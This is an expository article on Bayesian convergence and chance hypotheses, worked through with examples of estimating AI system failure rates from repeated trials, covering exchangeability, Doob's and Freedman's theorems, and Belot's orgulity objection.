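# Bayesian Convergence on Chance Hypotheses When Failure Rates Shift With Context

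## Chance hypotheses, failure rates and updating on evidence

Bayesian convergence is the tendency of a person's opinions about an unknown chance to settle on the true value as observations accumulate, provided the person revises those opinions by the rules of probability. The idea goes back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. Statisticians, philosophers of science and engineers who certify software rely on it, as do people who estimate how often an artificial intelligence (AI) system will fail. They run the system many times, count the failures, and infer how likely the next run is to fail. Whether this inference is sound depends on what stays the same from run to run. Much changes between runs of an AI system, because requests and users vary and developers replace the model every few months.

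### Chance and credence

The inference involves two kinds of probability. A chance is the objective probability of an outcome in a given set-up, regardless of what anyone believes. Examples are the chance that a tritium atom decays within a year and the chance that a coding assistant answers a certain request with a broken program. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), argued that science needs both, and he distinguished both from frequency. A coin with a 50% chance of heads on every toss may still land heads 60 times in 100. Strictly, that 50% chance belongs to the whole set-up, including the coin, the tosser, the landing surface and the air. An AI system's chance of failure likewise belongs to the system together with its surroundings.

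A chance hypothesis is a claim about what the chances are, such as "this system fails on 1% of requests". People can spread their credence over several of them. In Lewis's example, someone has 27% credence that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

What licenses this sum is a rule that Lewis called the Principal Principle. Let *C* be a reasonable initial credence function, *A* an outcome, *X* the proposition that the chance of *A* at some time is *x*, and *E* any further evidence that is compatible with *X* and "admissible" at that time. Then

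$$C(A \mid X E) = x.$$

In words, credence in an outcome, given a chance hypothesis and admissible evidence *E*, equals the chance of that outcome under the hypothesis. Suppose someone remains certain that a coin is fair although it has landed heads 86 times in 100. That certainty may be unreasonable, but given it, Lewis held, credence in heads on the next toss should stay at 50%, because past tosses bear on the next one only through what they indicate about its chance. Such evidence is admissible. A crystal ball that reliably shows the coming toss, an example from *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, provides inadmissible evidence because it bears on the outcome directly, and whoever has looked into it should disregard the 50%. Lewis offered no definition of admissibility, and he later replaced the Principle with a variant, but the two hardly differ for ordinary repeated trials.

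The Principle matters for learning because it supplies the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence on each hypothesis. Two people who disagree about how plausible a 1% failure rate is must still both give credence 0.01 to a failure on the next trial, supposing that the rate is 1%. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, objects that the Principle alone does not quite establish this. It ties credence to chances in the actual world, whereas "a fair die rolled twice gives two sixes with probability 1/36" would be true even if no fair die existed. On Sprenger's account, a person first supposes that the hypothesis governs the system and then applies the Principle within that supposition. This gives the same numbers, but the change is useful for AI systems because hardly anyone believes that a hypothesis as simple as "1% on every request" is exactly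 true.

### One update by hand

Conditionalisation is the rule for changing credences over time: on learning *E*, a person replaces the credence in each hypothesis by its prior credence conditional on *E*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. Drop every possibility that *E* excludes to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The ratios among the surviving possibilities stay as they were. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' theorem turns this into a multiplication of odds:

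$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

Let *H*₁ be the hypothesis that a system fails on 1% of trials and *H*₂ the hypothesis that it fails on 0.1%, and suppose the prior odds are even. The first trial fails. A failure has probability 0.01 under *H*₁ and 0.001 under *H*₂, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and credence in *H*₁ rises from 50% to 10/11, or about 90.9%. The second trial succeeds. The likelihood ratio for a success is 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, so the odds fall to 9.91:1 and credence in *H*₁ falls to about 90.8%.

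One failure moved credence by 41 percentage points, and one success moved it back by less than a tenth of a point. It would take 255 successes in a row to bring the odds back to even. A success does little to distinguish two hypotheses that both make failure rare, because both make success nearly certain.

### Trials of the same kind

The second step of that calculation assumed the same two chances as the first. Trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they share one chance of failure and do not influence one another. If that chance is *θ*, any particular record of *n* trials with *k* failures has probability *θ*ᵏ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, regardless of the order of the failures. Someone who is sure that the trials are i.i.d. can therefore discard the log and keep only *n* and *k*.

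Whether trials are i.i.d. depends on their chances. The corresponding notion for credences is exchangeability. Trials are exchangeable for a person when their order makes no difference to that person's credences. Exchangeable trials need not be independent in the person's credences, and if they are, the person cannot learn from one trial about the next. With even odds on *H*₁ and *H*₂, credence that the next trial fails is 0.55%, and after one failure it rises to 0.92%. The trials are independent under each hypothesis, but a person who does not know which hypothesis is true takes one failure as evidence that others will follow. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable credences over an infinite sequence of trials are always those of someone who takes the trials to be i.i.d. with an unknown chance and spreads credence over its possible values.

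Exchangeability is easy to lose. For example, someone who knows that the developer swapped the model after trial 500 has no reason to treat a failure on trial 20 and a failure on trial 900 alike. A trial's context is the set of circumstances that can affect its chance of failure, such as the model version, the kind of request and the user. The context mix, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, is how often each context occurs relative to the others. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which studies systems built from several language models, uses contexts to restore exchangeability within groups of requests. The assessor sorts requests by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, until the requests in each group are exchangeable in difficulty.

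### Where the chance in an AI failure comes from

Two things make a computer program's failures a matter of chance, and the more obvious one is random sampling. A large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Operators can turn off random sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token.

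In practice some variation usually remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes asking a large open-weight model for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the same request and at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on other users' traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting tiny numerical differences can change which token the model chooses. Once the researchers had made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

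A model can write different code from run to run and still succeed every time. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct. On harder work, success also varies from run to run. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday office tasks, scored three runs on each of 94 tasks. The best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% in all three runs.

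Those two figures also show that the chance of success differed between tasks. The agent's success rate on single runs was 68.2%. If every task had had that chance, three independent runs would have produced at least one success on about 97% of the tasks and three successes on about 32%. The actual results cluster at three successes or none, as they would if the agent almost always solved some tasks and almost always failed others. How much results vary on the same task also depends on the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of 50 tasks under identical conditions, in which results changed on 18.0% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46.0% for the least consistent. The 46.0% figure is uncertain, since another campaign with the same model gave 25.3% on the 87 tasks from which the 50 were drawn.

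The other source of chance is the arrival of requests, and it operates even when the program is perfectly deterministic. Such a program either always fails on a given input or never does. Its failure rate is then the share of incoming requests that land on the bad inputs:

$$\theta = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x),$$

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next request is *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, illustrate this with a safety monitor that can go wrong only on inputs of 50 or more. Small inputs are far more common in their example, and inputs of 50 or more make up about 0.57% of traffic, so the failure rate cannot exceed that, however badly the monitor behaves there. They treat a randomised program as a deterministic one with the random seed as an extra input, which brings sampling under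 the same formula. Equivalently, *F*(*x*) can take values between 0 and 1, as the chance of failure on request *x*.

A list of known faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each appeared on average about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2.

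The failure rates here are chances relative to a set-up, "a request arrives from these users and the service answers it", which leaves open the input, the seed and the server load. A philosopher may doubt that they are chances at all, because once those details are fixed the outcome is settled, and any remaining uncertainty is only the observer's ignorance. Chance relative to a set-up is a looser notion than Lewis's, on which the chance of an event depends on the whole history of the world up to that moment. But it is enough for updating, which requires only hypotheses that assign definite probabilities to possible records of success and failure.

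### What a failure rate is relative to

An AI system's failure rate depends partly on the mix of contexts in which it is used, so it isn't a fixed property of the system. Zhao cites a comparison from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025), in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who asked both kinds of question equally often would see it fail about 27% of the time. The same model would fail about 13% of the time with nine easier questions to every harder one, and about 41% with the proportions reversed.

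The failure rate also depends on what counts as the model. Zhao lists the weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the sampling settings, the documents the system can retrieve, the filters on its output and the routing of requests between servers. A change to any of these may make earlier counts a poor guide. The scoring rule matters as much. If a system declines to answer a hard question, one grader may count that as a failure and another as proper caution, and the two will report different rates from the same transcripts. A new rubric or judge can change the measured rate even when the service stays the same, and when another language model does the judging, its biases, such as a bias toward long answers, affect the count.

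The dependence on context reflects an old difficulty in probability theory, the reference class problem, which is the problem of deciding which group of cases fixes the probability of a particular case. A single request may be a legal question, a question in Polish and a question from a first-time user, and the system may fail at a different rate in each of those groups. The overall rate is the probability of failure for a request picked at random from the whole mix, but it is the wrong number for a request already known to be of the harder kind. For GPT-4o, credence in failure should be near 45%, not the overall 27%, when a question is known to come from the second test.

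Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, proposed narrowing the class of cases until no further division changes the rate. This is sound in principle, but for a deterministic program the narrowing ends only when each class contains all failures or all successes, and long before then most classes contain no recorded trials. An assessor has to stop earlier, at classes broad enough to supply data and narrow enough that their members are roughly alike. Deciding where to stop requires judgement about the system as well as the failure counts.

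Lewis described the situation experimenters hope for, in which every trial has the same chance of failure regardless of how earlier trials went. Conditionalising then concentrates credence around the observed frequency, unless the prior is hopelessly biased. An AI service in daily use seldom stays in that situation for long. Its developer can change the model, its users can bring new kinds of request, and whoever scores the answers can change the standard, sometimes without telling the person who keeps the count. Which of the model, the requests and the standard must stay fixed for that person to learn the chance of failure from frequencies, and how much can the person still learn when one of them changes?

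## How observed frequencies concentrate credence on a fixed chance

Suppose the model, the mix of requests and the scoring standard all stay the same, so that the trials are i.i.d. and the only thing the assessor does not know is their shared chance of failure. If the assessor's prior does not rule out the true chance, conditionalising on the record will almost certainly concentrate credence around it, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many trials this takes.

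### Drift towards the true hypothesis

Each trial multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. If the rival failure rates are again 1% and 0.1%, a failure adds ln 10, or about 2.303, to the log odds in favour of 1%, and a success subtracts ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.00905. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with rare large steps up and frequent tiny steps down.

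The walk's direction depends on how often failures occur, and on average it moves towards the true chance. If the chance of failure is 1%, the average step is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905, or about +0.0141. If it is 0.1%, the average step is 0.001 × 2.303 − 0.999 × 0.00905, or about −0.0067.

The size of the drift is a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes,

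$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This is the average log likelihood ratio of *P* over *Q* when *P* generates the outcomes. For a trial that can only succeed or fail, with chance of failure *p* on the true hypothesis and *q* on the false one, it becomes

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. When *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) is averaged over outcomes that *P* generates, the *P*(*x*) cancels, leaving a sum of *Q*(*x*) that cannot exceed 1. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logs is lower than the log of the average unless the ratio never varies. So if a false hypothesis differs at all from the true one in its chances, its log odds against the true one fall on average.

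In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state the general result for i.i.d. data. Each trial changes the log posterior odds of the true hypothesis over any false one by an independent amount whose mean is the divergence. After *n* trials, the log odds have grown by roughly *n* times the divergence, so the odds grow roughly exponentially.

Starting from even odds between failure rates of 1% and 0.1%, the expected log odds in favour of the true rate reach ln 1,000 (6.91) after about 490 trials if the true rate is 1%, and after about 1,025 if it is 0.1%. The second case is slower because only successes are evidence for the lower rate, and each success changes the log odds very little.

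These are averages, and the odds from a single record can grow much more slowly. When the true chance of failure is 1%, the odds in its favour reach 1,000 to 1 at 490 trials only if the system has failed at least five times, which has a probability of about 54%. At 1,000 trials seven failures are enough, and the probability of at least that many is about 87%.

The expected log odds drift more slowly when the two hypothesized chances are closer together. If the hypotheses are 1% and 1.1%, and 1% is true, the drift is only 0.000047 nats per trial, so the expected log odds take about 146,000 trials to reach ln 1,000. For a small gap *δ* between the chances, the drift is close to *δ*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

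### A continuous range of chances

An assessor usually considers more than two candidates for the chance of failure *θ*. It could be any number between 0 and 1, and the prior is then a density over that interval. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times *θ*ᵏ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that convergence in this setting means the posterior concentrates on smaller and smaller intervals around the true chance.

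The calculation is especially easy if the prior belongs to the Beta family. A Beta(*a*, *b*) density is proportional to *θ*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *θ*)ᵇ⁻¹, and multiplying it by the likelihood only changes the exponents:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

Updating adds the number of failures to *a* and the number of successes to *b*. The posterior mean, (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), is also the credence that the next trial will fail.

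The uniform prior, which treats all values of *θ* alike, is Beta(1, 1). Three failures in 1,000 trials turn it into Beta(4, 998). This posterior peaks at the observed frequency of 0.3%, but its long tail towards higher rates raises its mean to 0.4%. It gives 95% credence to the range from about 0.11% to 0.87%, an eightfold spread. More trials with the same observed frequency would narrow this range as follows.

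| Record | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 1,000 | Beta(4, 998) | 0.399% | 0.199% |
| 30 failures in 10,000 | Beta(31, 9,971) | 0.310% | 0.056% |
| 300 failures in 100,000 | Beta(301, 99,701) | 0.301% | 0.017% |

The standard deviation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of *n*, so ten times the precision requires about a hundred times as many trials. This follows from the drift, because a rival hypothesis at distance *δ* from the truth loses about *nδ*²/(2*θ*(1 − *θ*)) nats over *n* trials. That loss is large only when *δ* is large compared with √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*), so closer rivals remain credible.

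The prior matters less as trials accumulate. Someone who expected a failure rate near 10%, with prior Beta(10, 90), starts with a prior equivalent to 100 imagined trials. After 3 failures in 1,000 trials, their posterior mean is 1.18%, about three times that of someone with a uniform prior. After 300 failures in 100,000 trials, the two means are 0.310% and 0.301%. Their forecasts also converge, which is a simple case of merging.

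A prior need not be a Beta density, or even precise, for the assessor to limit its influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a bound for any prior density that is positive everywhere. Let *L* be the posterior credence that a uniform prior would give to some range of chances, and let the actual prior density outside that range never exceed *K* times its density inside. The actual posterior credence in the range is then at least

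$$\frac{1}{1 + K\left(\frac{1}{L} - 1\right)}.$$

After 3 failures in 1,000 trials, the uniform prior gives 99.0% credence that the failure rate is below 1%. A sceptic with *K* = 10 must still have at least 90.8% credence in that claim. After 30 failures in 10,000 trials, the credence would be above 99.9999% even with *K* = 1,000,000.

By the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the posterior for large *n* is close to a normal distribution, centred for these trials on the observed frequency, with standard deviation √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*). This approximation does not depend on the prior. The textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* lists the theorem's conditions. The true value must lie in the interior of the range, the outcome probabilities must vary smoothly with *θ*, the data must be able to distinguish the true value from distant ones, and the prior must have a continuous density that is positive at the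 true value.

The normal approximation can be poor when failures are few, even if there are many trials. For 3 failures in 1,000 trials, it gives a 95% range from −0.04% to 0.64%, which includes impossible negative values and ends too low at the top. A record with no failures is the extreme case and needs separate treatment.

### What exchangeability adds

All of this began with an unknown chance. De Finetti, who did not believe in objective chances, showed that a person can get the same mathematics without assuming one. In exact form, his representation theorem states that for exchangeable credences over an infinite sequence of successes and failures there is exactly one probability distribution *μ* over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every *n* and every particular record of *n* trials with *k* failures,

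$$P(\text{record}) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\mu(\theta).$$

Here *μ* acts as a prior over an unknown chance *θ*, so anyone with exchangeable credences learns from frequencies exactly as if failure had a fixed chance. Someone who rejects chances can read *μ* as an opinion about the long-run frequency of failure. Diaconis and Freedman use the theorem to show that the correspondence between priors and exchangeable credences is continuous in both directions, so a small change in either means a small change in the other.

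The theorem needs an infinite sequence, or at least one that the assessor could imagine continuing without end. Suppose an assessor knows that exactly one of two test cases fails and runs them in random order. The two orders are equally credible, so the credences are exchangeable. But no mixture of i.i.d. trials can reproduce them, because every such mixture gives some credence to two failures or two successes, and the assessor has ruled out both.

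The theorem also does not show that the trials share one chance. It describes the opinions of someone who already assumes that order is irrelevant. Such a person draws the same conclusion from ten failures scattered over 1,000 trials as from ten failures in the first 100 and none afterwards, although the second record suggests a repair. Conditionalisation will never correct this, because an exchangeable prior gives no credence to a change at a particular trial.

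### Doob's guarantee

The result that posteriors converge on the truth goes back to Laplace, according to *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008). The most general version for i.i.d. trials comes from Joseph Doob, who published it in the late 1940s with little more than an outline of a proof. Miller (2018) gives a full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*.

The theorem covers almost any kind of observation and almost any set of hypotheses. Its two substantial assumptions are that the trials are i.i.d. under each hypothesis and that any two hypotheses give different probabilities to at least one possible outcome (the hypotheses are "identifiable"). Under these assumptions, there is a set of hypotheses with prior probability 1 such that, if any hypothesis in the set is true, the posterior credence in each neighbourhood of that hypothesis tends to 1 with chance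 1.

The proof relies on the fact that people who plan to conditionalise cannot expect their credence in a hypothesis to rise or to fall. Their credence today equals the average of their possible credences tomorrow, weighted by how probable they find the evidence that would lead to each. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability one. The limit here is the credence that the person would have after seeing the entire infinite record. By the law of large numbers, that record gives the true frequency of every outcome, and by identifiability only one hypothesis matches those frequencies. The person's credence in any neighbourhood of the true hypothesis therefore converges to 1. Most of Miller's work goes into the technical step of showing that the map from infinite records to hypotheses is regular enough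 for conditional probabilities to make sense.

This argument fails at its last step without identifiability. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of someone who must infer from tosses alone both a coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses can settle the bias, but they don't change the prior credence about the denomination. The i.i.d. assumption matters because the argument relies on the law of large numbers to produce a stable frequency. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states the theorem for a hidden quantity whose value stays fixed as observations accumulate.

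Doob's theorem allows convergence to fail on a set of prior probability zero, and that set can be large. If someone is certain at the outset that the failure rate is exactly 0.1%, they give that value prior probability one. The theorem holds for this person, but their posterior converges to the true rate only if that rate is 0.1%. Miller accepts the example but thinks it shows only that the prior was badly chosen. With finitely many unknown numbers and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have total volume zero. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) likewise treats them as small in such problems. Miller concedes, however, that an assessor cannot use the theorem to determine whether a given value is among the exceptions. Belot also objects that it is arrogant for people to be certain of their own convergence.

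If the assessor considers only a countable list of hypotheses, the difficulty disappears, because a set of prior probability zero cannot contain a hypothesis with positive prior credence. Bengio and colleagues use this setting to design a guardrail that would block an AI system's action if its probability of harm might be too high. The probability of harm under the true hypothesis is unknown, so they find the hypothesis with the greatest product of posterior credence and probability of harm, and use its probability of harm as a bound. The bound is safe once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior credence. The chosen hypothesis then has at least as large a product as the true one and no more credence, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. The result guarantees that the true hypothesis will have the highest posterior credence after some finite number of observations, but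 does not give the number.

### Freedman's support condition

In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman calls Doob's result entirely satisfactory if nature picks the true value at random from a known distribution and the prior is that distribution. An assessor usually has one system with one unknown failure rate and a prior chosen partly for convenience, and so needs to know exactly which values the method can find.

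Freedman showed that, for trials with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges on the true hypothesis if and only if that hypothesis lies in the support of the prior. For a failure rate, this means that the prior must give positive credence to every open interval around the true value, however narrow. The true value itself may have credence zero, as every single value does under a uniform prior.

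Any positive amount of credence near the true chance is enough for convergence. If the observed frequency of failures in *n* trials is *f*, the likelihood of *θ* is exactly exp(−*nD*(*f* ‖ *θ*)) times that of *f*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As *n* grows, the likelihoods of values near *f* therefore grow exponentially relative to those of values further away, while the prior odds stay fixed. For example, suppose the true chance is 1% and someone starts with odds of a million to one in favour of 0.1% over 1%. Those odds equal 13.8 nats, which the evidence offsets in about 980 trials on average.

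Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, later strengthened this half of the argument. If a prior gives every reasonable region at least some minimum credence, the posterior concentrates near the observed frequencies for every possible record. Luck affects only whether the observed frequencies approach the chances. Belot points out that a fair coin could, in principle, land heads on a third of its tosses forever. Any reasonable observer would then become ever more certain that the coin is biased, although the chance of such a sequence is zero.

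When the true rate lies outside the support of the prior, more data make the assessor more confident in a wrong rate. Suppose someone is sure that a system fails on at most 0.1% of requests and spreads credence evenly below that limit. If the true rate is 1%, their credence will concentrate just below 0.1%. Something similar happens in the two-hypothesis example, where only 1% and 0.1% have any credence and the average step changes sign at a failure rate of about 0.39%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the assessor becomes practically certain of 1%, which is twice the true rate, and if it is 0.3%, they become practically certain of 0.1%, which is a third of it. Bengio and colleagues note the general pattern for i.i.d. data and a misspecified model with a countable list of hypotheses, which is that credence gathers on the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

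### Records with unlimited kinds of outcome

Freedman also found that support no longer guarantees convergence on the true distribution when the list of possible outcomes is infinite. For instance, an assessor might record the step at which an AI agent makes its first error, which could be step 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. If the chance of error is the same at every step, the step number follows a geometric distribution. In Freedman's example the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, which here would mean a one-in-four chance of error at each step. He constructed a prior that gives positive credence to every neighbourhood of this distribution, but for almost every sequence of data the posterior converges on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

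Two distributions over an infinite list of outcomes count as neighbours if they nearly agree about any chosen finite set of them, even if they differ greatly about the rest. A hypothesis can therefore be almost exactly right about the first twenty steps and still give an error at step 50 far too low a probability, so the first run that ends there counts heavily against it. Its divergence from the truth may be infinite even when the two are close neighbours. If all the credence near the truth is on such hypotheses, the data will shift that credence elsewhere. Freedman's explanation was that any finite record is informative about only finitely many outcomes, while the assessor must draw conclusions about all of them, so a strong prejudice about the rare ones can be disastrous.

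In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that excludes this. Her theorem, which *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) compares with Doob's, requires the prior to give positive credence to hypotheses within any small Kullback-Leibler divergence of the truth. It also requires statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from hypotheses outside its neighbourhood. The posterior then converges at that particular truth, with no unidentified exceptions. When each trial either succeeds or fails and the true chance is strictly between 0 and 1, chances near the truth have small divergence from it, so Schwartz's credence condition and Freedman's support condition coincide.

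Freedman's remedy was to restrict the prior. In the simplest version, the assessor imagines a stick of length one and breaks off a random fraction as the probability of the first outcome, then a random fraction of the remainder for the second, and so on, with independent breaks. Such priors, called tail-free, converge whatever the true distribution. But Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that convergence can fail when a lump of credence on one particular distribution is added to a tail-free prior. This answered an objection that Diaconis and Freedman report from other Bayesians, that nobody would ever use a prior like Freedman's original one, because putting a lump on a favoured hypothesis and spreading the rest over alternatives is standard in hypothesis testing.

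Diaconis and Freedman state that when the list of possible outcomes is infinite, the posterior does not converge for most combinations, in a topological sense, of a prior and a true distribution. An assessor who records only success or failure avoids this problem because there are only two outcomes. One who records the step of the first error can make the list finite by pooling everything after step 50 into a single category, though this loses detail about long runs. Alternatively, the assessor can assume that the chance of error is the same at every step, which leaves only one unknown number, but that assumption could be false.

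### Finite records and trials that differ

Doob's and Freedman's theorems describe what happens in the limit, but an assessor always has a finite record. A likelihood ratio convergence theorem by the philosopher James Hawthorne, in the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), applies to finite records. It gives a lower bound on the probability, if hypothesis *h* is true, that *n* observations will reduce the likelihood ratio of a rival *j* to *h* below a chosen small number *ε*. The bound does not depend on priors. A small enough likelihood ratio will outweigh any finite prior odds in a rival's favour, even if people revise their priors along the way, provided they do not lower the prior of the true hypothesis towards zero too quickly.

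The first part concerns outcomes that are impossible under the rival hypothesis. If each of *m* observations has a chance of at least *δ* of producing such an outcome, the probability of refuting the rival is at least 1 − (1 − *δ*)ᵐ. With *δ* = 0.1 and 19 observations, this lower bound is 86.5%.

Failure rates such as 1% and 0.1% exclude neither success nor failure, so they fall under the second part. Let *D̄* be the average over the *n* observations of the divergence of the rival from the true hypothesis, measured in bits (logarithms to base 2). Let *γ* be a number below about 0.135 such that no possible outcome makes the likelihood ratio of the rival to the truth smaller than *γ*. If *D̄* is greater than −(log *ε*)/*n*, then

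$$P(\text{ratio} < \varepsilon \mid h) \;>\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{(\log\gamma)^2}{\left(\bar{D} + \frac{\log\varepsilon}{n}\right)^2}.$$

For a true failure rate of 1% and a rival hypothesis of 0.1%, *D̄* is 0.0203 bits and *γ* can be 0.1. With *ε* = 1/1,000, the theorem begins to apply at 492 trials, but the bound stays below zero until about 28,000. It guarantees a probability of at least 73% at 100,000 trials and 97% at a million. The direct calculation gave about 87% at 1,000 trials. The bound is loose because it allows for steps as large as log *γ* on every trial, whereas here only failures produce such steps, and they occur on one trial in a hundred. Hawthorne describes the bound as overly cautious and advises computing the probability directly once the hypotheses are known. The theorem is useful for showing, before anyone has chosen hypotheses, that a finite number of trials will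 be enough.

Unlike the other results, it also does not require the observations to be alike. It requires them to be independent given each hypothesis, which Hawthorne divides into two conditions. Setting up a further test must not change the probabilities of the earlier results, and the results so far must not change the probability of the next one. These conditions make the likelihood of the whole record a product of separate likelihoods. The log likelihood ratios then add up, and so do their averages, which cannot be negative but need not be equal.

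If the results depend on one another, treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Suppose a server outage makes 50 consecutive requests fail. An assessor who counts 50 separate failures multiplies the odds in favour of a 1% failure rate over a 0.1% rate by 10⁵⁰, although one outage caused them all. Hawthorne's remedy is to group dependent results and treat each group as a single observation, using the group's probability under each hypothesis. He also gives a more general version of the theorem that does not require the independence conditions.

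Because trials may differ, a chance hypothesis can assign a separate failure rate to each kind of request. Suppose two hypotheses agree that a system fails on 1% of easy requests, but the true one puts the failure rate on hard requests at 20% and its rival puts it at 10%. Easy requests don't help distinguish the two hypotheses, while each hard request adds an average of 0.044 nats to the log odds in favor of the true one. If one request in five is hard, the expected log odds rise from zero to ln 1,000 in about 780 requests, regardless of the order in which the two kinds arrive. If the hard requests stop, the odds stay the same no matter how many more easy requests are observed.

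## Whether certainty of convergence is overconfident

By Doob's theorem, an assessor who can tell the hypotheses apart gives probability 1 to ending up near the truth. The philosopher Belot regards this as a defect in Bayesianism, because Bayesians have to be certain of success even on problems where failure is the normal outcome. Belot calls this certainty "orgulity", an old word for pride, but does not blame Bayesians for the failures themselves, since every method of inference fails on some problems.

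### What "typical" means

Failure to converge can be normal and still have probability zero only if "normal" has a meaning that does not depend on probability. Belot takes such a meaning from topology. A set of infinite records of successes and failures is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a finite record that no member of the set begins with. For example, the set of records in which a system never fails twice in a row is nowhere dense, because adding two failures to any finite record produces one that no member begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A property is typical, or normal in this sense, if the records that lack it form a meagre set.

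A game gives an equivalent test of whether a set is meagre. Two players build an infinite record by taking turns appending finite blocks of results of any length. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that keeps the resulting record out of the set, whatever the first player does. The set of records in which failures eventually stop is meagre, since the second player can append a failure on every turn.

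### Belot's four kinds of problem

For a coin of unknown bias, Freedman showed that any prior with every bias in its support converges on the true one, and Belot adds that such priors are typical. Convergence is much harder for a process with an infinite list of possible outcomes. A typical prior there also has every hypothesis in its support, but it converges on the truth only if the truth belongs to a certain meagre set. Convergence is still possible with tail-free priors. If the coin's denomination is also unknown, Bayesians themselves do not expect the tosses to reveal it.

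Belot's main argument concerns a different kind of question, one about the whole infinite record. Someone sees a sequence of zeros and ones bit by bit and must judge whether it is periodic, say, or eventually constant. Similarly, someone assessing a system might ask whether its failures will ever stop for good. Every finite record could continue either way. Belot's standard for success is low. Credence in "the failures will stop" should eventually stay at or above one half if they do stop, and below one half if they do not.

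Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would bring credence to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. Suppose an assessor gives even odds to two hypotheses. Under the first, the system has a one-half chance of failing on every trial. Under the second, it has that chance through some trial *k* and never fails again. Given the second hypothesis, the assessor's credence in each value of *k* is 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). Just after a failure on trial *m*, the odds that the failures will stop are 1 to *m* + 1.

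A failure on trial 9 therefore leaves 9% credence that the failures will stop. Six successes raise it to 51%, and a failure on trial 16 cuts it to under 6%. After a failure on trial 999, it takes 19 successes to raise the credence above one half again. If long enough runs of successes keep ending in a failure, the assessor will alternate forever between thinking it more likely that the failures will stop and thinking it more likely that they will continue.

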